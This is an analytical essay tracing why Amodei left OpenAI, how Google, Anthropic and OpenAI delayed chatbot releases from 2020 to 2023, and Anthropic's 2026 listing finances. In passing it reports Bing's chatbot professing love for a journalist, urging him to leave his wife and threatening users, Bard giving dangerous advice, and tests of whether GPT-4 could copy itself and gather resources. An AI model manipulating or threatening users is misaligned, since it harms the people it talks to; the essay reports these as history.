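Amodei gave his fullest early answer in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said he and his colleagues had held two beliefs more strongly than most people at OpenAI. One was that more compute would keep making models better, almost without limit. The other was that models would also need safety work, because compute alone would not give them values. The group trusted one another and wanted to work together.

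This explains what the group had in common, but not why its members couldn't pursue both beliefs at OpenAI, which was scaling up its models and also employed safety researchers. Amodei went further in 2025 at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said OpenAI's leaders had generally accepted the scaling hypothesis, but he and his colleagues didn't feel the leaders were taking its consequences seriously, meaning both the difficulty of controlling the models and the effects of their use by people, companies and states. He declined to give the reasons in detail.

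The Information gave the common version during OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023, writing that Amodei and others had worried about how quickly the company was commercialising its technology. A year later, Lex Fridman asked Amodei why he had left. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei says it is untrue that his group left because it disliked the Microsoft deal or because it disliked commercialisation. He had helped build GPT-3 and been involved in selling it. He cared about doing these things cautiously and honestly, with safety as more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting".

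Amodei denied only that he opposed selling models at all. Someone who accepts sales can still object to when a company sells a model, to whom, or after how much testing, and these are all disputes about release. He also acknowledged a lot of discussion about exactly how to do the Microsoft deal.

Roose's account is harder to reconcile with the denial. According to Roose, Amodei resented Altman and Brockman's decision to commercialise OpenAI because he thought it betrayed the original aim of working without needing a financial return. He may have disliked the decision but left for other reasons. He may also have become less critical of commerce since he began running a company that sells models.

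In later interviews, Dario Amodei put more weight on people than on policy. He said in a 2025 interview that he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, The Decoder reported. He had led the GPT-3 project, but people above him made the main decisions about governance, safety studies and release. In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, he asked why anyone would argue with a person when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", according to Business Today (2026).

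These answers don't contradict one another, but Amodei has an interest in all of them, because an explanation based on principle is better for Anthropic's reputation than one based on office politics. Anthropic presents itself as the safer company, and by 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### The clause about helping a rival

Karen Hao's book puts more emphasis on distrust of Altman. In *Gods and Demons* she writes that Anthropic's founders disagreed with OpenAI's executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Amodei took it very seriously, so he saw Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal as more than ordinary corporate evasiveness. He thought such behaviour in someone who might control AGI could endanger humanity.

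One dispute concerned the merge-and-assist clause in OpenAI's charter. It promised that if another organisation came closer to building AGI safely, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. Tech Brew reports that, according to Amodei's notes, this clause was his top safety demand during the Microsoft negotiations. The clause offered a way to end a race, because the company that had fallen behind would give up instead of taking more risks to catch up.

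According to the New Yorker account in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman agreed to Amodei's demand. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him.

In Roose's slightly different account, Amodei insisted that Microsoft should have no veto over a future takeover of OpenAI, which was the most likely way for the promise to be kept, and Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree. The two accounts could describe different stages of the negotiation. Notes made at the time are better evidence than memories, but these notes are Amodei's own, and both accounts of what Altman told him seem to come mainly from Amodei's side.

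The dispute was about policy as well as honesty, because an investor with a veto could have kept OpenAI in a race that its charter required it to leave. Yet Amodei stayed for another 18 months, accepting a promotion in November 2019 and then training GPT-3 on the supercomputer Microsoft had built. This supports his claim that he did not leave because of the deal, though the deal may have destroyed much of his trust in Altman.

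### Power, promises and credit

Hagey and Jin also describe a series of personal conflicts. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, most of whom they do not name. The table lists the main episodes that they and Roose describe.

| When | The conflict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | At Musk's request, Brockman and Sutskever listed what each employee had contributed. OpenAI then dismissed 10% to 20% of its staff of 60, which Amodei thought cruel. | Unnamed interviewees |
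| Late 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever considered raising money by selling AGI to governments. | An email from Amodei; unnamed interviewees; partly denied by OpenAI |
| Early 2018 | Altman promised Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, but had told those two that they could fire him. | Unnamed interviewees |
| After GPT-1 | Dario and Daniela Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project. | Unnamed interviewees |
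| November 2019 | Amodei became vice president, with a promise of as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. | An email from Altman to the board |
| A few months later | Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. | Unnamed interviewees; Altman remembers it somewhat differently |
| March 2020 | Brockman accused Daniela Amodei, in a peer review, of creating bureaucracy to get her way. She rebutted it point by point. | Written reviews, as described by Hagey and Jin |

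Most of these conflicts had little to do with how soon to release a model. The plan to sell AGI is an exception, because it concerned who should get the most powerful systems. Five people told Roose that Brockman and Sutskever had proposed auctioning AGI to governments, including those of the United States and other major powers. The two men reasoned that a government would eventually seize such important technology, so OpenAI might as well sell it first and use the money for development.

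Hagey and Jin report that Amodei thought selling to Russia and China was tantamount to treason and considered resigning. In a December 2017 email, he warned that the plan would intensify an arms race and undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The email is good evidence that executives discussed a plan like this, but not of how seriously they took it.

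Whoever ran the language-model project had a large say in what OpenAI trained next, so even a personal feud over it could affect strategy. Alec Radford, whose research had started the GPT series, did not want to work with Brockman. Amodei announced this at a staff meeting, and Radford was mortified at being used in an argument between executives.

A disagreement from the summer of 2020 was more directly about release. While GPT-3 was in private testing, Amodei asked Altman which customers OpenAI had approved. Altman sent him a list, but Amodei later said he had found a longer one that Altman had never mentioned. This is Amodei's claim, and its significance depends on why the lists differed. An out-of-date list would be an administrative mistake, but deliberately hiding customers from the head of research would have kept him from judging how widely people were using GPT-3.

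### The view from OpenAI

Brockman traces the difference between the companies to an argument in 2016 at the house Amodei shared with his sister and her future husband, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropic organisation. Brockman thought AI developers should tell all Americans what was coming. Amodei preferred to tell the government first about sensitive subjects such as the speed of progress. Brockman concluded that Amodei and Karnofsky did not want the public to know what was happening at the frontier of AI.

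In Brockman's account, the people who later founded Anthropic were more secretive as well as more cautious. He was speaking with hindsight, and Amodei has since become one of the most outspoken public figures on the effects of AI. But Brockman identifies a real drawback of slow release, which is that people outside the laboratory know less about what its models can do.

Altman's written farewell was friendly, and at the Musk trial in May 2026 he defended his own character, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to CBS News. He also recalled the bad atmosphere of OpenAI's early years. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports his testimony that Musk had demotivated key researchers by ranking their accomplishments. This fits the unnamed sources' description of the 2017 dismissals, though Altman had an obvious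 reason to blame Musk.

Others besides Amodei complained about Altman's honesty. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman in 2023, testified that the board had acted because of a pattern of behaviour involving his candour and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever, who had not been one of Amodei's allies, began that process by taking his own concerns to her. Their evidence makes Amodei's general complaint more believable, but it can't establish what happened over Microsoft's veto or the customer list. After Altman returned, an internal investigation cleared him of accusations that he had been manipulative and dishonest, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*.

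### The parting memo

In late 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei said that he would have to report directly to the board and that he could not work with Brockman. They do not mention any demand for slower releases. Amodei may have wanted to report to the board so that he could influence release decisions, but his terms concerned his authority and his colleagues.

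Amodei set out his disagreement with OpenAI's strategy in a long memo during his last weeks there. He divided AI companies into two types. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, tries to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A "public good" company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

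Hagey and Jin don't say whether the percentages referred to money, staff or something else, so the ratio is hard to compare with what Anthropic later did. It does support Amodei's claim that he had no objection to commerce as such, since he wanted a quarter of the company's activity to be commercial. But it also suggests that he thought OpenAI had become too commercial. The memo is the best evidence that the two sides disagreed about strategy, because Amodei wrote it before he had a rival company to promote.

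A company that spends most of its effort on the public good still has to pay for its computers, and its public-good work brings in little money. In the CFR interview, Amodei said Anthropic's research on the inner workings of its models had no commercial value for about the first four years.

### The charge that the founders accelerated AI

Some critics in the AI safety community think that concern about safety cannot explain the split, because Anthropic's founders had done so much to speed up AI development. They had measured the scaling laws, trained GPT-2 and GPT-3, and published papers that showed competitors how to follow. Several, including Amodei, had also worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which later helped turn language models into popular products. The founders had also warned about a race, but they started another company to compete in it.

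The group had defended fast scaling partly by arguing that other laboratories would build large models anyway, but the critics dispute this. One critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and gives Amodei's circle much of the responsibility. That is much longer than Cottier's estimate of six months, but Cottier considered only OpenAI's papers.

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that the critics were one-sided and that many of their factual claims were wrong. The employee also disagreed with them about the value of Anthropic's safety research and thought commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. The reply did not answer each charge individually. The critic who made the charges at greatest length admitted skipping many nuances and leaving out other good things Anthropic's staff had done. An early investor in Anthropic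 argued that its founders would have raised the money without him.

That last reply reasonably defends the investor, but it implies that the founders could have started a competitor whatever he did. Amodei told Big Technology Podcast (2025) that Anthropic had raised a little under $20 billion by July 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without the two companies' rivalry.

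Amodei defends founding a competitor by arguing that a successful company can influence others by example. He told Fridman that arguing with a boss about strategy achieves little, whereas competitors will copy good practices that attract customers and staff. He calls this a "race to the top". But competitors can copy a better model as well as a safer way to release it, so a company's success may also encourage them to go faster.

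Amodei had pushed for rapid scaling himself, so the critics are right that the split was not over how fast to train models. His push for scaling is consistent with a sincere concern about safety, because he planned to train models quickly and then release them slowly. But it also means that the founders helped create the competitive pressure that made slow release difficult.

### How much did release matter?

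If OpenAI had promised in late 2020 to test its next model for an extra year before selling access, Amodei would probably still have left, assuming Hagey and Jin have his terms right. He no longer believed Altman's promises, so he would have had little reason to trust this one, and he would still have had to report to Altman and work alongside Brockman.

The timing suggests that the disagreement over release mattered more than Amodei's earlier grievances. He had stayed through the dismissals, the plan to sell AGI and the Microsoft veto. He left in the same year that OpenAI launched its first commercial product and licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. By then he could see that he would not decide how OpenAI released the models he built, and 龙 writes that he was increasingly sure he would not stay to develop GPT-4.

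GPT-3 may also have made it easier to leave OpenAI. It showed that a fairly small team with enough money could build a leading model, and several of the people who knew how were ready to go with Dario Amodei. Their belief in scaling also made starting again seem more worthwhile, and made it seem riskier to leave decisions to someone they distrusted.

The dispute over release therefore probably helped cause the split but was not enough to cause it alone. Distrust of OpenAI's leaders seems to have been the more immediate cause, and disagreements about customers, Microsoft and safety added to that distrust and made it matter more. Personal quarrels probably also affected who left and how bitter the split became. Nobody can separate these causes precisely, because most of the evidence comes from current or former employees of the two companies.

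## What happened to the companies that waited?

Supporters of slow release hoped that a delay would allow time for safety work and prevent a race. Between 2020 and 2023, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld a working language model from the public for months or years, and these delays partly test both hopes.

| Model | When the developer had it | When outsiders could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | Never under that name |
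| LaMDA (Google) | May 2021 | August 2022 for small test groups, March 2023 in the chatbot Bard |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Spring or summer 2022 | March 2023, for approved customers |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | February 2023 in Microsoft's Bing, March 2023 from OpenAI |

The dates for Google are those on which it first described each model in public, so its researchers had working versions somewhat earlier.

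### Google's refusals

The Google engineer Daniel De Freitas started building a chatbot as a side project around 2018. Google published a paper on the chatbot, Meena, in January 2020. The team had trained it on 40 billion words of public conversations from social media.

To test Meena, Google asked people to judge whether each of its replies made sense and whether it was specific. A reply to a tennis fan that mentions Roger Federer is specific, whereas "that's nice" would fit almost any remark. Meena scored 79%, compared with 56% for Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot, and 86% for people, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world* (2020). Google also reported in the Meena paper that versions with a lower loss held better conversations. It therefore had its own evidence that a lower loss brought useful abilities four months before OpenAI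 published the GPT-3 paper.

The team wanted to release Meena in a limited way, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but Google's leaders refused. The fullest account is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* (2023), a republished Wall Street Journal investigation. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Meena until 2020, said the leaders thought the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted those principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on military drones. A spokesman told the Journal only that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years" (9to5Google, 2023).

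Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, joined the project. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and gave it more data and compute. De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to let outside researchers use it, then to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and later to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not approve the demonstration.

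At Google's annual conference in May 2021, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. Google considered releasing a version a year later. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, said Google dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy inside the company. Google said his concerns had no merit and dismissed him after he published his conversations with the model. In August 2022 Google let small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app that restricted them to a few set activities.

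### Safety, reputation or search revenue?

Google had several reasons to be careful, and they all led to the same decision. Some employees remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into supporting Hitler in 2016. LaMDA itself made things up. People who used tools based on it told the Journal that it sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Google had also just been through a public dispute with Timnit Gebru over her paper on the risks of such models. (She says Google fired her, which Google denies.)

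Current and former employees said executives also feared for Google's reputation and for its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. A search engine earns money when people click on advertisements beside a list of links, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives them less reason to click. Shazeer later attributed the decision to the ordinary caution of a large company, which has a lot to lose from a program that can say anything and may not gain much.

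Google's response to ChatGPT helps to separate these motives. Within ten weeks it announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA's technology, although executives admitted that accuracy was still a problem. Google said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product, and that people were now so excited that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google also said LaMDA had improved since 2020, but it cannot have improved enough in ten weeks to explain the change. Competition had given Google more to lose by waiting. Its safety concerns may well have been sincere, but Google let them delay a release only while the delay did it little harm.

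### What Google's delay cost and bought

Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay, but did not promise to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose chatbots play characters such as Socrates or a psychologist. Shazeer said they decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character's technology and brought both men back, according to The Wall Street Journal. Google was paying partly to rehire people it had lost by refusing to release LaMDA.

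Google spent some of the wait working on safety. It said it had raised LaMDA's scores for safety and accuracy over the years and was training its models to indicate when they lacked an answer. These were real improvements, although the chatbot still invented answers. Google has not shown that it had to withhold the chatbot from the public to make them.

No competitor slowed down. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 less than five months after the Meena paper, and researchers who left Google became competitors. Google had not offered to wait if others did, so nobody had a reason to respond. Few people outside the industry learned how well chatbots could already talk, which left the public less prepared when one was released.

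### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

In March 2023, Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it was now starting to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also said that it generally did not publish research that made models more capable, and tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities, because it did not want to speed up progress.

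At Anthropic, Amodei could make this decision himself, and it fits the position he had reportedly taken at OpenAI, where he wanted to train models quickly and release them slowly.

In his TIME profile *Inside Anthropic* (2024), Billy Perrigo dates the decision to summer 2022, when Anthropic had just finished training a new chatbot. Amodei chose to keep testing it inside the company, which then had about 50 employees, and ChatGPT came out about three months later. The chatbot he hesitated to release may not have been the first version of Claude.

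His later explanations give more weight to the risk of starting a race. In 2025 he told the CFR audience that Anthropic had delayed the release by about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties and of whether it wanted to be the company that started a race. In February 2026 he said on a podcast that Anthropic had feared setting off an "arms race" that would leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. He made all of these statements after ChatGPT's release, when it was obvious that a chatbot could start a race.

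### How much time did Anthropic gain?

Amodei thinks "the world gained a few months" from Anthropic's decision to wait. If the model was ready in August 2022, Anthropic waited about seven months before launching Claude on 14 March 2023. Only the first half of that wait, before ChatGPT launched on 30 November, could have postponed the race. Counting from the spring of 2022 would add a few months to that half. After ChatGPT's launch, waiting could help only if Anthropic used the time to make Claude safer. Amodei's estimate is therefore about right, if Claude would have had the same effect as ChatGPT.

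Christiano and Habryka estimated that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by between one and 16 weeks, assuming that other people would have noticed language models before long anyway. On that assumption, even if holding Claude back for three months delayed the race by as long, it might have delayed AGI by only a few weeks.

Anthropic produced safety research in this period. In December 2022 it published a paper on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, then learns from the improved versions. It also worked on red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke harmful answers, and on using models to write tests for other models. Anthropic has argued that this sort of research needs large models because they behave differently from small ones.

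That is a good argument for training Claude, but a weaker one for keeping it private, because Anthropic could have done the research while customers used the model. Private testing also has limits. Amodei said at the CFR event that developers do not truly know what a model can do until they have deployed it to a million people, which is very close to Altman's case for early release. A company can reconcile private testing with early release by testing for the dangers it can think of and then releasing the model gradually to find the rest, but a longer private stage does little about dangers nobody has thought of.

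### Who paid for the delay?

Anthropic bore most of the cost. Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said the company had probably given up the lead in consumer AI, according to NDTV. Perrigo thought the delay had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Nobody can check either claim, since a startup with 50 employees might not have had the computers or the staff to serve tens of millions of people. Anthropic survived the delay, and by the start of 2026 its annualised revenue was about $10 billion.

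In 2024 Amodei said of the decision, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but added that it was not clear-cut. He compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose two companies get 3 each if both wait and 1 each if both release. If only one releases, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by releasing, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival waits and 1 instead of 0 if its rival releases.

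Anthropic behaved as the game predicts once OpenAI had moved. Amodei summed up the company's thinking as "the arms race has kicked off", so it could now release its own model. A policy of waiting until the gap closes lets the least patient competitor choose the date. It keeps the company from starting the race but doesn't stop others from doing so.

Some readers doubted that the gap explained the timing. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, one asked why the company needed to release Claude at all, since this would only intensify the race. Another recalled that the first limited release came about two months after FTX went bankrupt and a month before Google invested $300 million. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had been Anthropic's biggest funder, with $500 million. Anthropic may have needed a product to show new investors. ChatGPT came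 out in the same month that FTX collapsed, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

### OpenAI's "low-key research preview"

OpenAI did not expect much to follow from ChatGPT's release. Will Douglas Heaven interviewed its developers for MIT Technology Review in early 2023 and found that the company had regarded it as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology. OpenAI wanted public feedback to help fix the model's faults. "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance," said Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on it. Developers could already use the underlying model, a descendant of GPT-3 called GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's API.

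OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. Brockman told Forbes that nobody at the company had been "that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In autumn 2022 OpenAI had put the chatbot aside to work on tools for particular fields, and it changed its mind only in November.

Competition seems to have been one reason OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* (2025), an excerpt from an anniversary article, says Altman went ahead partly to beat a competitor to market and partly to see how ordinary people would use the model. Some employees worried that the company was rushing out an unfinished product. The Atlantic had reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic. If those rumours influenced the decision, Anthropic's restraint in keeping Claude from the public failed to prevent competitive pressure, because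 OpenAI had heard enough to worry about being second but could not know that Anthropic had decided to wait.

On 30 November 2022 Altman announced ChatGPT on Twitter as an "early demo" with many limitations. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), the launch was so quiet that many employees missed it, including some who worked on safety. Others had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman said it reached a million users in five days. The bank UBS later estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

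The staff's guesses are useful evidence about iterative deployment. Altman's case for it depends on releasing systems in small steps so that society can adapt to each one. ChatGPT was only slightly more capable than what customers already had, but it was free and easy to use, and it had an enormous effect on the public and on competitors. Limiting how much each release improves on the last therefore does not let a developer control how strongly people react.

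### Google's code red

In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Pichai moved teams onto AI products, and the company planned a "green lane" to speed up the products' safety and fairness reviews.

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the mistake became widely known. Investors were reacting to a hurried launch, so the loss can't simply be attributed to Google's earlier caution.

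Google then had its own staff test Bard, and some of them begged it not to launch the chatbot. One called Bard a "pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy", according to Bloomberg, which spoke to 18 current and former employees and whose reporting InsideHook summarised in 2023. Testers said Bard had given dangerous advice on landing a plane and on scuba diving. Some at Google disagreed, saying that the checks worked well and that Bard was safer than other chatbots. Google opened Bard to the public in Britain and the United States on 21 March.

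In April Google merged its two main laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. For years they had competed for computers and run separate language projects, and the merger put both groups to work on one family of models, Gemini.

Google's years of caution left it with a working model, researchers who knew the model's faults and an existing review process, so it could respond within months. But it applied that process least strictly when it first released a chatbot to the general public.

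### Bing and the testing of GPT-4

OpenAI was more patient with its better model, GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released on 14 March 2023. More than 50 outside experts tried to get dangerous help from the model in fields such as chemistry and computer security, according to the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's risks. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether an early version could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and found that it could not do so effectively. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer a request for forbidden content.

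These seven months are the best example from the period of a company using a lead in the way Amodei had proposed. The testers found specific problems, and OpenAI changed the model before release. OpenAI also gave up far less by waiting than Anthropic had, because ChatGPT was already bringing in users and no rival had a public model as good as GPT-4. But its competitors did not slow down, and Google spent the last three months of the wait hurrying to catch up.

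Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February, before the testing had ended. Five weeks later it confirmed that the chatbot had been running on a version of GPT-4. Kevin Roose, then at The New York Times, published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. It threatened other users and argued with them about what year it was.

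Microsoft called the new Bing a work in progress. On 17 February it limited conversations to five questions each, because the chatbot tended to go wrong in long ones, but it soon began to relax the limit. Fox Business notes that the chatbot's failures made Google's caution look more sensible than it had a few weeks before. The failures embarrassed Microsoft and upset some users, but there is no good evidence that they did lasting damage.

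Supporters of early release can fairly say that the public found a fault in days and that Microsoft fixed the worst of it about as quickly. But anyone who talked to the chatbot for two hours might have found the fault, so a few more weeks of private testing could have revealed it too. Bing also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's plan. Even if a developer delays its own launch, the public can still get its model early through a partner.

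### Did Anthropic's delay send a signal?

In *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner asked how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. They wrote it for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner worked there and was also a director of OpenAI.

Their answer was costly signals, which are statements or actions that would cost the sender something if it failed to keep its word. An insincere company has less reason to pay, so the cost makes the message more believable. They described four kinds:

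- tying hands, such as a public promise to test models, which would be embarrassing to break
- sunk costs, which the sender pays at the start, such as building a testing facility
- installment costs, which the sender goes on paying in future, such as continuing inspections
- reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start but may recover, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

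The researchers classed Anthropic's delay as an installment cost, because the company kept giving up revenue for as long as it waited. They thought the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid "the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have spurred. They were referring mainly to competitors such as Google, which sped up its reviews. The researchers acknowledged that GPT-3.5 was already in wide use before ChatGPT, which they thought was presumably why OpenAI had not tested it as thoroughly as GPT-4. But they thought ChatGPT's launch had drowned out the message of caution OpenAI tried to send with GPT-4's system card.

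Perrigo found that many people in the AI safety community took Anthropic's delay as proof that it put safety ahead of money, and gave Amodei more credit than other executives for his warnings. The delay was much less useful as a message to competitors. Anthropic published its explanation in March 2023, when it was already releasing Claude and its competitors were already racing. Before that, an outsider who heard about an unreleased chatbot could not tell whether the company was being careful or wasn't ready.

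Anthropic's reputation also has commercial value. Jack Clark told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show "that a safer technology makes more money". If he is right, Anthropic may recover some of what it lost by delaying. That doesn't make the company insincere, but it would make the delay weaker evidence of its sincerity.

The New York Times reported that Altman complained to Toner that the paper criticised OpenAI while praising Anthropic, and told colleagues that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how the public interprets companies' intentions. Altman then tried to remove her from the board, and she later accused him of lying to other directors to do so. The board dismissed him in November, but Toner has said that it was already seriously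 discussing his dismissal before the argument over the paper.

Both had a point about the paper. A director who publicly compares her company unfavourably with a competitor puts the company in a difficult position, particularly during an investigation. But OpenAI had tasked its nonprofit board with putting the mission before the company's commercial interests, which is hard to do if board members cannot criticise a launch.

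### If they had released earlier

Most judgements of these delays depend on what would have happened without them, which is hardest to know for LaMDA. If Google had opened it to everyone in May 2021, the boom might have started 18 months earlier, with a weaker model and less experience of training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Or the public might have reacted as it did to Tay. Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, online but withdrew it after three days because critics found that it invented facts. A similar failure in 2021 could have put companies off chatbots for years.

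If Anthropic had released Claude in August 2022, it might have had the success that ChatGPT had that November, but Anthropic was small and almost unknown. ChatGPT's success may have depended on OpenAI's reputation, the free website or luck. The people who built ChatGPT misjudged the size of its audience by a factor of at least ten, so any claim about how the public would have received Claude is uncertain.

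It is also unclear what would have happened if OpenAI had waited too. By autumn 2022, Stable Diffusion and other image generators had already made investors enthusiastic about AI, Character had opened its chatbots to the public, and GPT-4 was finished. A boom by the middle of 2023 seems likely even without ChatGPT. Google might then have kept its slower reviews for a few more months, but nobody knows whether it would have used the extra time to make a better Bard.

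Each of these companies decided independently to wait. None of them told its competitors how long it would hold its model back or offered to hold it longer if they did the same. OpenAI, for example, had heard a rumour that Anthropic had a chatbot, but had no promise from Anthropic to hold it back. The delays of 2020 to 2023 therefore did not test the kind of cooperation that Askell and colleagues had proposed.

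## Can a company that depends on sales still hold a model back?

When Anthropic kept its first chatbot private in 2022, it had about 50 employees and no sales to protect. By November 2026 it was a listed company worth more than $1 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI still held back models or stopped some training in 2026, but most of these measures lasted only days or weeks, or restricted only part of what a model could do.

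### How much the companies need to sell

Anthropic published its accounts in an S-1, the prospectus that American companies file before selling shares to the public, in October 2026. The table combines figures from Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which used an updated version of the filing.

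| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion at an annual rate, up 47% from the second quarter, when revenue had more than doubled. Its net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months was mainly an accounting charge. The company had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did.

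OpenAI's figures are less certain. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. The same month, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The November share sale raised about $79 billion more, and a private sale to six technology companies raised another $26 billion. Together, these sums cover just over a quarter of the commitments. Unless Anthropic can cancel or resell some of the compute, the remaining $658 billion or so will have to come from customers or new investors.

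Only $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, so Anthropic could afford to delay a model for a few months. It would have difficulty meeting its payments if it stopped growing, as Amodei implied in February when he warned about buying compute too early.

Customers could also leave quickly. Most pay for what they use, so if a rival releases a better model while Anthropic holds one back, they can send their work elsewhere without waiting for a contract to end. The five largest customers provide about a quarter of revenue.

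Outside shareholders have less power than customers do. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thought the trust looked better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety. So the founders can hold a model back even if investors object, but little in this structure would make them do so.

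Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic also warned investors that using AI in its own research might improve its models faster than it could develop safeguards for them, as Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reported.

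A prospectus is strong evidence of what a company plans, because investors can sue over false statements in it. But a company selling shares also has a reason to sound like an ordinary business, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a set of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. If its models improved faster than it could add the safeguards, Anthropic would have to pause training more powerful ones, according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

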